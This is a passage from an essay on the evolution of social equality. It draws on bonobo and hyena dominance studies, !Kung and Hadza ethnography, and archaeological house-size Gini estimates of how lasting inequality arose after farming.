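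A different objection is that Huchard and colleagues found no general link between female coalitions and female power when they compared species. The animal cognition specialist Antonio Osuna Mascaró concludes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study questions the social dominance of males in most primate societies* (2025) that coalitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for female dominance. This is a good reason not to treat bonobos as a model for primates in general, but it doesn't show that coalitions are unimportant in bonobos.

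It is less clear why bonobo females can cooperate in this way. They are mostly unrelated immigrants, so they cannot rely on family alliances as many monkeys do. According to *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, one theory is that food is more plentiful and reliable where bonobos live, which lets females stay together all year. Chimpanzee females spend more time apart when fruit is scarce, and a female feeding alone has no allies nearby to help her.

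### Bonobo males are not gentle

Female bonobos may be powerful simply because the males are peaceful. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, natural selection acted against aggressive male bonobos, much as breeders select against aggressive dogs. Mouginot and colleagues tested one of this hypothesis's predictions by comparing the Gombe chimpanzees with 12 male bonobos from three communities at Kokolopori, where observers had followed individual males in the same way.

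Aggressive acts involving these males were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos as among the chimpanzees, and acts with physical contact were 3.0 times as frequent. Most of the aggressive acts were between males. The bonobo males were aggressive towards females 16 times in 2,047 hours, and females were aggressive towards them 82 times. Two males with the highest rates of contact aggression also fathered 80% of the offspring sired by the males in the sample.

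The Hawk–Dove game, in which animals fight less often when losing does more harm, may explain the difference. Male chimpanzees had an ally in 13.2% of their aggressive acts, compared with 1.0% for male bonobos, so a chimpanzee who starts a fight risks facing several opponents. Male chimpanzees also need one another to defend their territory. On this account, coalitions make fights more dangerous and therefore less frequent. Brian Hare, who helped develop the self-domestication hypothesis, conceded in The New York Times (2024) that parts of it need refinement, but still saw a basic difference: "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't."

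The finding on overall aggression may not apply to the two species in general. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) found no overall difference between the species in 22 zoo groups, though groups of the same species varied a great deal. They also cite a comparison of two other wild communities in which chimpanzee males had more contact aggression. The direction of aggression was more consistent. Bonobo females targeted males more than chimpanzee females did, and chimpanzee males directed a larger share of their aggression at females than bonobo males did. The counting method explains part of the difference between females, since three females attacking one male counted as three acts.

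Male bonobos, then, are willing to fight when they benefit from it, but they seldom fight females. The risk of facing a female coalition would produce this pattern, as would a mating system in which males gain little from coercion, but a generally mild temperament would not. The first two explanations depend on what females can do to males or withhold from them, and neither requires males to care about fairness.

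### Spotted hyenas and the threat of support

Female spotted hyenas usually dominate males, and biologists long attributed this to the females' size and aggressiveness. In *Social support drives female dominance in the spotted hyaena*, Vullioud, Davidian and colleagues (2018) tested whether support from allies was a better explanation. They analysed 4,133 contests among 748 hyenas from eight clans in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater. For each contest, an algorithm relied largely on kinship to estimate which of the two animals other hyenas would be more likely to help.

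The hyena with more potential support usually won, whatever its sex or weight, even without another hyena joining in. Females tend to have more support because most males leave their birth clan and lose their allies. *The power of social support*, a summary from Leibniz-IZW, the research institute behind the study, reports that female dominance was nearly absolute in clans with a high proportion of immigrant males. In clans where many males had stayed in the clan of their birth, males won almost as often as females.

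McCormick, Laubach and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating drivers of female dominance in the spotted hyena*, disagreed that support fully explains female dominance. In 30 years of observations of three clans in Kenya's Maasai Mara, adult females started aggression about twice as often as males. Males, even those still living among their relatives, were more likely to submit without provocation. Females were also less likely than males to receive help when they attacked, and they easily defeated immigrant males without it.

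These results conflict less than they seem to, because McCormick and colleagues counted actual help, while Vullioud and colleagues estimated potential help. If the threat of help is enough, a female will rarely need the help itself and should often win without it. McCormick and colleagues accept this possibility. But it is harder to explain through support alone why males who had never lost their relatives were submissive, so sex differences in temperament probably matter too.

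Female hyenas mostly inherit their allies by staying in the clan they were born into, whereas female bonobos have to find theirs among strangers. Bonobos therefore provide better evidence that social skill can make up for a lack of physical strength. This skill gives female bonobos power, but having power doesn't necessarily mean they use it fairly.

### A change of rank is not the end of rank

In one respect, female bonobos are a first step towards human egalitarianism. When a coalition of females drives off a male who threatens an infant, it stops a stronger individual from using his strength. Observers have also found no sign that male bonobos force females to mate as a regular strategy. Females are much freer in such a community than they would be among chimpanzees.

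But bonobos still have a hierarchy despite these coalitions. In Kokoalongo in 2020, the males ranked at the bottom. Females often control the most valuable food, such as a fresh kill, and eat on the ground while males wait in the branches. Male bonobos also have steeper hierarchies among themselves than male chimpanzees, according to earlier work that Mouginot and colleagues cite. In *Tolerant food sharing and reciprocity*, Jaeggi, Stevens and van Schaik (2010) compared captive groups and found that every chimpanzee group had a shallower hierarchy than the bonobo groups.

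The differences between communities are hard to explain by intelligence. Ekalakala and Kokoalongo are bonobo communities at the same site, yet females won nearly all their conflicts with males in one and fewer than half in the other during some years. If the coalition hypothesis is right, males yield only where females can punish them, as the parity view predicts. Supporting the convergence view would require evidence that winners show restraint even when nobody can force them to, but these studies measured only who won.

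Anthropologists report that in levelling among hunter-gatherers, the winning coalition also keeps its own members out of the top position. But at Arnhem, the chimpanzee Yeroen helped another male, Nikkie, reach the top position, and in the bonobo communities a male or female held the top rank every year.

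## Ethnography of hunter-gatherers who restrain their leaders

Many hunter-gatherers have leaders, but the position carries far less power than a chimpanzee alpha's, so there is little to fight over. Richard Lee's *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in an egalitarian society* (1982) describes such leadership among the !Kung San of the Kalahari desert in southern Africa, many of whom call themselves Ju/'hoansi. A !Kung camp had about 15 to 30 people and was often named after one man or woman, usually an older person who had lived there longest or had married into the family that owned the waterhole.

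People listened to these leaders more than to others, but the leaders could only persuade. In 1964 Lee asked people around Dobe, in Botswana, who the chief of each waterhole was. The question puzzled the older people, and most could name only a headman whom the neighbouring Tswana had appointed. One man told Lee that of course the !Kung had headmen: "each one of us is headman over himself". An earlier ethnographer, Lorna Marshall, had written that a man called Gao was the rightful headman of another waterhole but had given up the position. Lee found Gao living at Dobe under the name Kasupe. Gao was shocked to hear of his title, then laughed and asked why the "boss" was living in rags. Marshall later called the word "headman" misleading.

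Some leaders were fine speakers, some were gruff and some said very little, but Lee found that none of them was arrogant, overbearing, boastful or aloof. Their huts and clothes were no better than other people's, and they did not use their influence to gain wealth or leisure.

### How the !Kung belittle a hunter's meat

Meat was more likely than anything else to give one man power over a !Kung camp. Plants provided most of the food, but everyone valued meat more, and one large kudu (a kind of antelope) supplied as many calories as 50 days of gathering. A hunter who decided who ate the meat could reward his friends and make others depend on him.

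The !Kung prevent arrogance partly through manners. A hunter who walks into camp and announces that he has killed a big animal commits a serious offence. The others make light of the animal's size, and a well-mannered hunter speaks poorly of it himself. They treat gifts the same way. Lee hardly ever heard "please" or "thank you", but he often heard put-downs and backhanded compliments. One man who had put on airs in his youth was still nicknamed "Big Chief".

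Lee reports that the !Kung find a stingy person irksome but an arrogant one dangerous, because "his pride will make him kill someone". They therefore see mockery as a precaution against violence. According to Observatory's *The Hunter-Gatherer Guide to Keeping Society Equal*, the Ju/'hoansi say they need to "cool young men's hearts". They also never let a hunter distribute his own meat, and others share it out while everyone watches. Mockery makes it harder for a good hunter to turn his skill into rank, and public sharing keeps him from using the meat as leverage.

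### Boehm's survey

Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, concluded that ordinary members of egalitarian societies keep their leaders weak on purpose. Anthropologists had mostly explained equality among foragers, and among egalitarian farmers and herders, by what Boehm calls automatic levelling, by which he means conditions that hinder hierarchy whatever people intend. Nomads cannot carry much wealth, herders can lose their cattle, and a leader whose band keeps changing has no lasting followers. Boehm objected that each of these explanations fits only some egalitarian peoples, while such peoples all live in small groups and disapprove of bossiness. He searched the ethnographic record for the methods they use to restrain their leaders.

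The methods range from mild to lethal. SIUE's *BOEHM*, a summary of Boehm's work from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, lists cool greetings, criticism, ridicule, open disobedience, ostracism, desertion (the group moves away from a bossy leader), expulsion and execution. The mild methods are easy, since anyone can laugh at a leader or ignore an order. Desertion works only if enough people leave. Killing is the most dangerous, but Boehm points out that a whole community can do it easily where leaders have no bodyguards or police and the society does not feud. Where clans feud, a man's own clan can still kill him without starting a cycle of revenge.

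Boehm found reports of such killings on several continents. Australian Aborigines in parts of Arnhem Land killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, also in Australia, handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to another group's vengeance party. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because their ethnographer did not think they consciously singled out aggressive people. The exclusion makes sense because his argument depends on people's intentions.

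Some of this evidence is thin. Boehm's source for the execution of "extremely aggressive men" among the !Kung is a page with one sentence on the subject, which refers to Lee's own earlier book. The number of reports also doesn't reliably show how often people used each method, because an ethnographer who learned of a killing would almost certainly record it, but one who heard people tease a leader might not.

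A larger problem is that finding these methods in egalitarian societies does not prove that they cause the equality. Boehm's argument would be weaker if ethnographers found small societies that stayed equal for generations without anyone objecting to bossiness, or if leaders often took power despite ridicule and threats.

Thomson and colleagues compared four African hunter-gatherer groups that probably have no recent common ancestry, using 666 observations from ethnographies. In three groups, people formed coalitions with shared moral views to suppress anyone who acted superior. The fourth group invested more labour in food it would eat later and used fewer levelling mechanisms. This fits Boehm's view that equality takes deliberate effort, but it also suggests that the effort depends on how people get their food.

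Thomson and colleagues chose African groups because these are among the most egalitarian known, so their results cannot show how common egalitarian foragers are. In an earlier worldwide search, they coded 400 passages and found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality. They caution that their search terms may have skewed the results.

### Woodburn and food that nobody stores

The anthropologist James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, had already linked equality to how people get their food. In 1982 he distinguished immediate-return foragers, who get an instant reward for their work, from delayed-return foragers, who invest labour in equipment or stores that will feed them later. Delayed returns tie people to one another. Someone who has helped build a fish trap, for example, has to stay on good terms with its other owners or lose the benefit of the work.

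In Woodburn's account, immediate-return foragers avoid ties of dependence because everyone has access to wild food and to the materials for huts and weapons. They learn the necessary skills by imitation, without owing anything to a teacher. People can also leave a camp whenever they like. This gives everyone a good outside option in bargaining, so a would-be ruler has little to offer and no way to keep his subjects.

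The !Kung mostly fit this account. Each person's possessions weighed less than 25 pounds. Even unpopular people had relatives who would welcome them in at least two or three camps. One old man told Lee that people who were here today and somewhere else tomorrow could hardly have a chief. Visitors did need permission to use a waterhole's resources, but this gave the owners little power, because they were a group of men and women rather than one person and expected to use their visitors' land in return.

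Meat can pass from a successful hunter to everyone else through demand sharing, in which people ask for a share, often loudly, instead of waiting for a gift. The anthropologist Nicolas Peterson introduced the term in 1993. The !Kung constantly badger one another to be more generous, and they make a hoarder give until everyone can see that nothing is left. Lee admits that outsiders found the demands repellent, and that the demands increased as an outsider gave more.

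The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones described some sharing as tolerated theft. Suppose a hunter has four portions of meat that are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to him, because each matters less than the one before. A neighbour with no meat values portions the same way. The hunter's fourth portion is worth 1 to him but 10 to the neighbour, so the neighbour will fight much harder for it. The third is worth 3 to the hunter and 6 to the neighbour, who already has one. Once each has two, the hunter will fight harder to keep his second portion than the neighbour will to get a third, so they end up with equal shares even if neither cares about equality. This assumes they are about equally dangerous, since a much stronger hunter could keep all four portions.

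Sharing also protects hunters from bad luck. A !Kung man killed one animal for every four days he hunted. If his chance of success is 25% each day and he eats only the meat he kills himself, he has a 32% chance of going four hunting days without meat (0.75⁴). If four men hunt separately and share, the chance that none of them kills anything in four days is about 1% (0.75¹⁶). Even a selfish hunter would want to belong to such a group, although a very successful one would gain less.

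In *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, Kristen Hawkes reviews challenges to the idea that equality among foragers shows a special human capacity for cooperation. She points out that a lack of wealth cannot fully explain the lack of hierarchy, because the other great apes have dominance hierarchies without any wealth. She argues that men hunt large animals largely for the status they gain when others eat the meat. If so, the !Kung habit of belittling a kill may limit how much admiration the hunter gets in return for the meat.

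### Weapons and temperament

The important difference between humans and other apes may be weapons. A strong chimpanzee can beat most rivals with his body, but even a very strong man can be killed with an arrow while he sleeps. Boehm reports that Woodburn regarded lethal retaliation as a powerful form of levelling among the Hadza, because a man could take revenge by stealth with little risk to himself. Boehm also says that a group can use weapons to kill a bully without much danger to any member. Stibbard-Hawkes (2020), in *Egalitarianism and democratized access to lethal weaponry*, called this a neglected approach to explaining equality.

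The Hawk–Dove game partly explains how weapons can discourage fighting. If a resource is worth 2 units and losing a fight does 4 units of harm, animals play hawk, the aggressive strategy, half the time. If weapons raise the harm to 20, they play hawk only a tenth of the time. But the game assumes equally strong opponents, and weapons may matter more because they make unequal opponents more equal.

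Bullies and the followers of chiefs have weapons too. Hierarchical foragers had them, and kings have ruled with them for thousands of years. Wide access to weapons may therefore help people resist a ruler, but it cannot keep them equal on its own. Weapons also make ordinary quarrels deadlier. According to the SIUE summary, homicide rates among egalitarian foragers can match those of some American inner cities, and the typical motive is adultery or revenge.

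Woodburn's version of the weapons argument also differs from Boehm's, in which people must agree about who is a bully and act together to form a reverse dominance hierarchy. In Woodburn's version, if any Hadza man could kill any other by stealth, each might leave the others alone out of fear, even without a coalition or a shared belief in equality.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham has argued that killing bullies changed human temperament. He observes that people are much less prone than chimpanzees to attack in sudden anger, but very capable of planned violence. In his view, once our ancestors could use language to plot together, groups of men killed those who used violence to get their way, so that over hundreds of thousands of years hot-tempered men left fewer descendants and people became milder. This resembles the self-domestication hypothesis about bonobos, but with executions as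 the selective pressure. Boehm also thinks that levelling selected against genes for antisocial aggression and favoured altruism.

The main objection is that nobody knows how often such killings happened in the distant past, or whether the victims had fewer children than other men. Even rare killings could have had an effect. In a simple model, a gene whose carriers have 1% fewer surviving children falls from 90% of the population to 10% in about 440 generations, or 11,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. But the model assumes a steady disadvantage, and a successful bully may father many children before anyone kills him. Men could also have become milder without executions if women preferred gentler men. Even if Wrangham is right, a mild temper is different from a sense of fairness, since a calm person may still exploit others when it is safe.

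### The inequalities that remain

The !Kung have inequalities in all seven of the domains that Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden list. The examples here come from Lee.

| Domain | Example among the !Kung |
|---|---|
| Bodily capacities | A man had to prove that he could hunt before a woman's parents fully accepted him |
| Social ties | Some people had standing invitations to many camps, others a welcome in only two or three |
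| Leadership | A few people's opinions carried more weight in discussions |
| Gender | Men did about two-thirds of the talking when men and women discussed something together |
| Age and knowledge | Camp leaders were often older people, and skilled healers had more invitations |
| Material wealth and land | Possessions differed little, but people from a waterhole's owning family had a stronger claim to lead |
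| Reproduction | Some leaders had many children and grandchildren in their camp, others few or none |

These differences are compatible with the strict definition of egalitarianism, because none of them lets one adult command another or keep another from food. An advantage in one domain also did not easily lead to an advantage in another. For example, a respected !Kung leader was no richer than his neighbours, whereas a king typically has office, wealth and armed men.

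Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden also found that people in these societies do not always act on a strong preference for equality. They attribute relative equality instead to individuals pursuing their own interests, especially status, resources and autonomy. People demand food when they are hungry, share to insure themselves or improve their reputation, restrain others who claim too much status, insist on consensus and leave when they dislike how others treat them. Their definition therefore requires only that most individuals can secure status, resources and autonomy, though a society might then qualify as egalitarian even if a sizeable minority of its adults could not refuse an order.

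Meliou and Ramoglou (2026), in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a commentary on the article, argue that the freedom to leave a camp is less useful to someone with small children, poor health or few relatives elsewhere. Even when everyone is free to join a discussion, age, gender and family ties affect who has influence. Demands for food also work better for people with many allies. They offer no new field data but suggest what ethnographers should record, including who actually moves, whose opinion prevails and who gets help when in need.

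### Women and men among the !Kung

Lee found that women produced about 56% of the food by weight and calories. Mothers, with help from other women, did more than 90% of the care of young children, but they could gather food with a child on their hip, and the other women in camp kept them from being isolated. Women could own waterholes and lead camps, although most leaders were men.

Marriage shows the limits of women's freedom and the sources of their leverage. Families arranged most first marriages, typically between a girl of 14 to 17 and a man several years older. But marriageable women were scarce, and the wife's family insisted that the couple live with them, often for three to ten years, while the husband proved himself as a hunter. Staying among relatives helped the wife, as it does in spotted hyenas. Many of these marriages soon broke up, usually because the wife ended them.

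Physical violence was much less balanced between the sexes. In 34 fights that Lee recorded between 1963 and 1969, men attacked women 14 times and a woman attacked a man once. Eleven of those 15 attacks were between husband and wife. All 25 killers in his homicide cases were men, as were 19 of the 22 victims. Rape, however, was extremely rare or absent.

Lee concluded that !Kung men and women had relatively equal roles. That seems fair when compared with most farming societies and states, and he thought !Kung women might have had higher status than women in some other foraging societies. Woodburn noted that men in delayed-return societies could have the right to give their female relatives in marriage. Still, a !Kung husband could hit his wife with little fear that she would hit back, so it would be hard to call them equal.

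### A shared value or mutual self-defence

Comparing !Kung men's relations with one another and with women helps test the parity view. A man who bullied another man faced someone who could kill him. His wife was much less likely to use violence if he bullied her, though she could leave him and often had relatives nearby. Men and women grew up with the same ideals, yet equality was stronger where the power to retaliate was more equal. Other differences between the sexes may also matter, but if the ideal of equality were enough by itself, it should have protected wives better.

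The !Kung seem to value equality as well as benefit from it. They call arrogance wrong, teach children to share, and play down their own achievements as well as other people's. Boehm suggests that bullying may have been the first behaviour that humans condemned as immoral. The !Kung also nag each other constantly to share, which suggests that they do not trust goodwill alone. Their generosity could still be sincere, because even a group of mostly generous people has to deal with a few who take advantage.

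A dispute at Dobe in the mid-1970s shows how hard it is to tell whether people reject a powerful leader on principle or to protect themselves. The government was sponsoring a well that would let the residents raise livestock, and someone had to register it in his name. Outsiders favoured !Xoma, who spoke the national language, Setswana, and could argue the !Kung case before the land board. The Dobe people chose a man who rarely spoke at meetings but was descended from an earlier owner of the waterhole. Lee thought they did not yet fully understand the threat to their land. If so, they kept to their ideal of a modest leader even when this might harm them. But !Xoma had no claim to Dobe, and a well in his name might have given him power over everyone else's water, so rejecting him could have been a sensible defence against a future boss.

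Both motives were probably at work, with self-defence helping to preserve the value. Lee expected it to give way because he thought dealing with Botswana's councils and land boards would require aggressive, articulate male leaders, whose rise he considered inevitable. The !Kung would then depend on people who could deal with a much stronger state, though they would be no less intelligent than before.

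That state also limits what the !Kung can tell us about the past. The Tswana had reached Dobe in the 1890s, about 70 years before Lee did, and had recruited local men as spokesmen and cattle managers. McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, criticize earlier anthropologists for assuming that because strong egalitarianism is common among modern foragers, it must have been the original human condition. Foragers who lived on richer land before there were farmers or states may have stored food and had chiefs. Ethnographers cannot observe those people. Archaeologists can look for storage pits and large houses, but not for mockery or demands for meat, which leave no physical remains.

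## How lasting inequality began, from excavated houses and stores

Archaeologists use house size as a rough measure of ancient wealth, assuming that richer households usually had larger homes. They compare houses from the same settlement and period, where climate, building materials and customs were much the same for everyone.

Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025), in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*, use "wealth" broadly. It includes having large harvests to store, many people working together in the household, or a member with an important ceremonial position, any of which might mean a household needs more space.

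### The Gini coefficient of a village

*Assessing neighborhoods, wealth differentials, and perceived inequality in preindustrial societies* (Thompson, Munson and colleagues, 2025) defines the Gini coefficient as half the average difference between all pairs of observations, divided by the mean. Suppose a village has five houses, with floor areas of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110 square metres. The mean area is 50 square metres. The table gives the difference in area for each pair.

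| | 30 m² | 40 m² | 50 m² | 110 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m² | 10 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| 30 m² | | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 40 m² | | | 10 | 70 |
| 50 m² | | | | 60 |

The ten differences add up to 400, so the average is 40. Half of that is 20, and 20 divided by 50 gives a Gini of 0.40. If the largest house had only 60 square metres, the mean would be 40, the average difference 20 and the Gini 0.25. (Some formulas also compare each house with itself, which would lower the first result to 0.32. The largest study of ancient houses corrects for this.)

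A village with four houses of 30 square metres and one of 130 also has a Gini of 0.40. It has four equal families and one rich one, whereas wealth rises more gradually in the first village. This difference might greatly affect whether the poorer families could unite against the richest, but the Gini does not measure it.

### What house size leaves out

Inequality estimates from house sizes agree fairly well with those from written records where both survive. On the Greek island of Delos, inscriptions give a wealth Gini of 0.51 and houses give 0.54. For the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, Spanish colonial documents give an income Gini of 0.8, and houses, including the royal palaces, give 0.75. The archaeologist Gary Feinman says in Popular Science's *Inequality isn’t inevitable, according to ‘unprecedented’ archeology study* that larger houses in Mexico's Valley of Oaxaca almost always had thicker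 walls and more elaborate features.

Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, found that societies whose households contained extended or multiple families had larger houses but not necessarily more unequal ones, so family size may not explain why some houses were larger than others. They also argue that house size tracks income better than wealth. When the number of houses in a settlement doubled, total floor area increased by a factor of about 2.2, close to what urban models predict for income. Storage took up a smaller share of larger houses, probably because the rich turned surplus food into money, precious objects or favours owed to them. These take little space, and a rich family might also own several houses, so house size gives only a minimum estimate of wealth inequality.

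The poorest people may be missing from measurements of house size. Servants and slaves often lived in the houses of the people they served, so their sleeping space counts toward their masters' wealth and their own poverty doesn't show. The researchers tried to record slavery at each site but had too little consistent information to use it.

Even where house size measures wealth well, it remains weak evidence of who could command whom.

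### The long delay after farming

Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, calculated Gini coefficients for 1,173 sites with 47,019 residential units, spanning more than 10,000 years. Because farming began at different times in different places, they dated each site relative to when farming became common in its area.

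| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0–1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1,500–3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3,000–4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Inequality was only slightly higher in the first 1,500 years of farming (about 60 generations) than before farming began. The later rise is harder to interpret because the rows contain different places. Nearly a third of the sites in the middle row are in central Mexico, and about two-thirds of those in the next row are in Britain. The last row has no sites from the Americas. The sites are also only those for which regional specialists had data.

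In *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) compared Ginis in the 2,000 years before and after people in each region took up crops, herding and animal traction (using animals to pull ploughs or loads). They found no clear change after any of the three. The Andean sample was too small to reveal much, but in western Asia the estimated changes were close to zero with little uncertainty.

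Some early communities were nonetheless very unequal. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, surveyed western Eurasia between 11,700 and 5,300 years ago and found that high inequality was rare and did not last. Large, enduring differences appeared there at least four thousand years after farming began. An explanation therefore has to cover both how some people became rich and why the rich began to stay rich.

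### When land became scarcer than labour

Early farmers may have stayed fairly equal because they had plenty of land. Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, distinguish labour-limited farming, where more land is available but there are too few people to work it, from land-limited farming, where there are plenty of people but little good land. The average Gini was 0.24 at 734 labour-limited sites and 0.39 at 442 land-limited ones, close to the 0.25 and 0.40 of the invented villages. Labour-limited sites were more equal on average in every world region, though a few regions had only one or two sites of one type. Inequality in storage space showed the same pattern. However, many individual sites did not fit the pattern.

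When land is scarce, people who own none have worse alternatives to working for those who do. The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed, whose model Kohler and colleagues cite, assume that an elite claims the best land and gives workers only what they could get on poorer land that is still open to all. Suppose a worker produces ten sacks of grain a year on the best land and could produce eight on open land. The owner has to leave the worker eight sacks and can keep two. If a growing population fills the better open land until what remains yields only four sacks, the owner can keep six, even though the worker still produces ten. A mathematical model by Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann links the same kind of loss of alternatives to despotism.

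Ploughing can have a similar effect, because a farmer with oxen can work much more land with fewer helpers. Conversable Economist's *Inequality from the Neolithic Era to the Bronze Age* (2024) quotes the economist Samuel Bowles as calling the ox-drawn plough "the robot of the late Neolithic" because it displaced labour. Slavery also strengthened the owners' position by turning workers into property that a family could accumulate and pass on.

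The evidence on ploughs is mixed. Kerig and colleagues estimate that inequality was slightly lower after animal traction became common, though the change could be due to chance. According to Bogaard and colleagues, early farmers in Europe and western Asia already had cattle that could pull, and could use them on small, carefully tended plots as well as to farm more land. The plough may therefore have raised inequality only where households used it to take over more land. Land-limited farming did last longer in the eastern hemisphere, which had draught animals, than in the western hemisphere, where it relied on human labour to build terraces and irrigation works.

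### Villages under towns

Inequality also varied with a settlement's position among its neighbours. Kohler and colleagues ranked each site by the number of levels in its settlement system (villages, towns and a city would make three) and by its own level within that system. Small, independent settlements had an average Gini slightly below 0.25 whether or not they farmed. Nearly all the increase after farming occurred in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy, and large settlements had Ginis about 0.10 higher than small ones.

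Kohler and colleagues suggest that families who moved to larger settlements left behind the neighbours they had shared food and favours with, and the customs that had kept anyone from rising too far. In the larger settlements, people who were slightly better off could also gain influence by settling disputes. This is plausible, but archaeologists infer that these customs weakened from the evidence of houses rather than from direct evidence. It is also unclear to what extent settlement hierarchies created rich families or resulted from them.

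City residents may not have seen some of the inequality around them. Thompson and colleagues divided more than 80 settlements into about 800 neighbourhoods and found that 78% of the neighbourhoods were less unequal than the settlement as a whole. Someone who mostly saw their neighbours would have had less reason to resent the rich.

Population growth contributed to these changes by using up land and filling towns, but population alone is a poor predictor of inequality. Ortman and colleagues found that a settlement's population explained 6% of the variation in Ginis, while average productivity, estimated from typical house size, explained 13%. Some regions, including Archaic Greece, became more productive and more equal at the same time. The idea that farming produced a surplus, which automatically produced a ruling class, is therefore too simple.

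### Storage without farming on the Northwest Coast

In 1982 the anthropologist Alain Testart argued that inequality depends more on storing food than on growing it. Foragers who live on large seasonal harvests, such as salmon or acorns, have to preserve food for the rest of the year and stay near their stores. Stored food is much easier to own, guard, lend or steal than wild animals are.

The Northwest Coast of North America is the best-known example of great inequality without farming. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, peoples such as the Tlingit and Haida lived in permanent winter villages of large plank houses and stored dried salmon. They grew no food crops, but they had hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves. Many of the slaves had been captured in raids or were descended from captives, and an owner could sell or kill them.

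Kohler and colleagues' sample includes 16 settlements on this coast, dated between 1000 BC and AD 910, with Ginis of up to 0.38. The highest is far above the average of 0.22 for sites without farming, though slightly below the average for land-limited farmers. A slave who lived in an owner's house would not have raised the Gini much, if at all. The sites are older than the European descriptions, so some may have had no slaves.

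People on the Northwest Coast stored food without farming, but storage is not the only possible cause of their inequality. Salmon swim through narrow stretches of river, where a family can claim the best fishing places and leave them to its children. People in early farming villages stored grain for centuries, yet their houses remained fairly similar in size, which suggests that storage does not produce great inequality by itself. The anthropologist Michael Gurven and colleagues, whom Kohler and colleagues quote, similarly concluded that inequality may require resources that are scarce and defensible.

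Many early farmers were also settled long before inequality rose, which weakens the case that sedentism, or living in one place all year, was enough to cause it. In *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) tested whether settlements grew more unequal the longer people lived in them. Settlements that lasted longer overall were slightly more unequal, but those that were already old when the measured houses were in use were not. Lawrence and colleagues think that large settlements were both longer-lived and more unequal because they could draw food and wealth from the countryside. The study cannot rule out that settled life might still be necessary for great inequality, because mobile camps seldom leave houses that archaeologists can measure.

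Evidence from fortifications fits the idea that wealth became more worth defending as land grew scarce. Bogaard and colleagues report that early fortified settlements tended to be fairly equal and that their walls seem to have protected people. Later walls more often surrounded unequal settlements and protected property.

### Wealth that children inherit

Differences in wealth last longer when parents can pass their wealth on. In 2009 Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues measured how closely children's wealth resembled their parents' in 21 small-scale societies. They counted physical strength and skills, social ties, and property such as land and livestock as wealth. On their scale, 0 means parents' wealth does not help predict their children's, and 1 means children of parents 10% richer than average can expect to be 10% richer too.

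Across all three kinds of wealth, transmission averaged about 0.2 among foragers and horticulturalists, who grow crops on small plots by hand, and about 0.4 among herders and among farmers who depended more on land. Inequality followed the same pattern, with Gini coefficients of roughly 0.25 in the first two groups and above 0.4 in the other two. The similarity between horticulturalists and foragers fits the long delay between the start of farming and the rise of lasting inequality.

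Inheritance on this scale is too weak to explain the whole difference, though. In a simple model, children receive a fraction β of their parents' advantage and then have good or bad luck. The long-run variance in the logarithm of wealth is the variance due to luck divided by (1 − β²). Raising β from 0.2 to 0.4 increases this variance by 14%. If wealth has the lognormal distribution common in economic data, a Gini of 0.25 would rise only to about 0.27. Inheritance could have raised inequality more where land or livestock passed to children much more reliably than the average suggests. Families might also have faced larger gains and losses in each generation, or used their wealth to acquire more.

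In *Inequality persistence circa 5000 BCE*, Collins describes early farmers buried with finely polished stone adzes, probably a sign of status. The chemistry of their tooth enamel, which forms in childhood, indicates that they grew up on food from the most fertile soil. The archaeologist Penny Bickle concluded that families were passing on access to the best land. If she is right, people inherited advantages for many generations before these grew into large and lasting differences between households.

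### Crops that are easy to tax

The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argued in 2022 that hierarchies grew where food was easy to take from the people who produced it. Grain ripens at a predictable time and keeps well, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry off a share. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest.

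Researchers found more political hierarchy where the land favoured cereals over roots and tubers, but found no similar effect of productive land in general. They looked at which crops the land suited, as well as what people grew, because rulers might force their subjects to plant grain. Hierarchy would then cause cereal farming rather than result from it.

This would help explain why productivity predicts inequality so poorly. Dried salmon also keeps well and is easy to seize, so a similar argument could apply to the Northwest Coast, even though its chiefs never built states. But farmers in western Asia grew cereals for thousands of years before the first states. Even when a crop is easy to tax, someone must be strong enough to collect the tax, and the farmers must be unable to drive the collector away or leave.

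### Large cities with modest inequality

Inequality was fairly low in some large cities. Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, asked regional experts to judge whether each society's political economy, leadership and architecture were closer to collective or autocratic rule. At sites with at least 50 measured houses, the number of levels in the political hierarchy explained 27% of the variation in Gini coefficients, and adding the governance score raised this to 42%.

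Lawrence and colleagues' sample includes 29 collectively governed centres in societies with at least three levels. Only two, Xochicalco and Tenochtitlan in Mexico, were more unequal than the trend for autocratic centres predicts. The less unequal ones include Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley. Lawrence and colleagues note that these three cities were also long-lived, so a city with modest inequality can last a long time.

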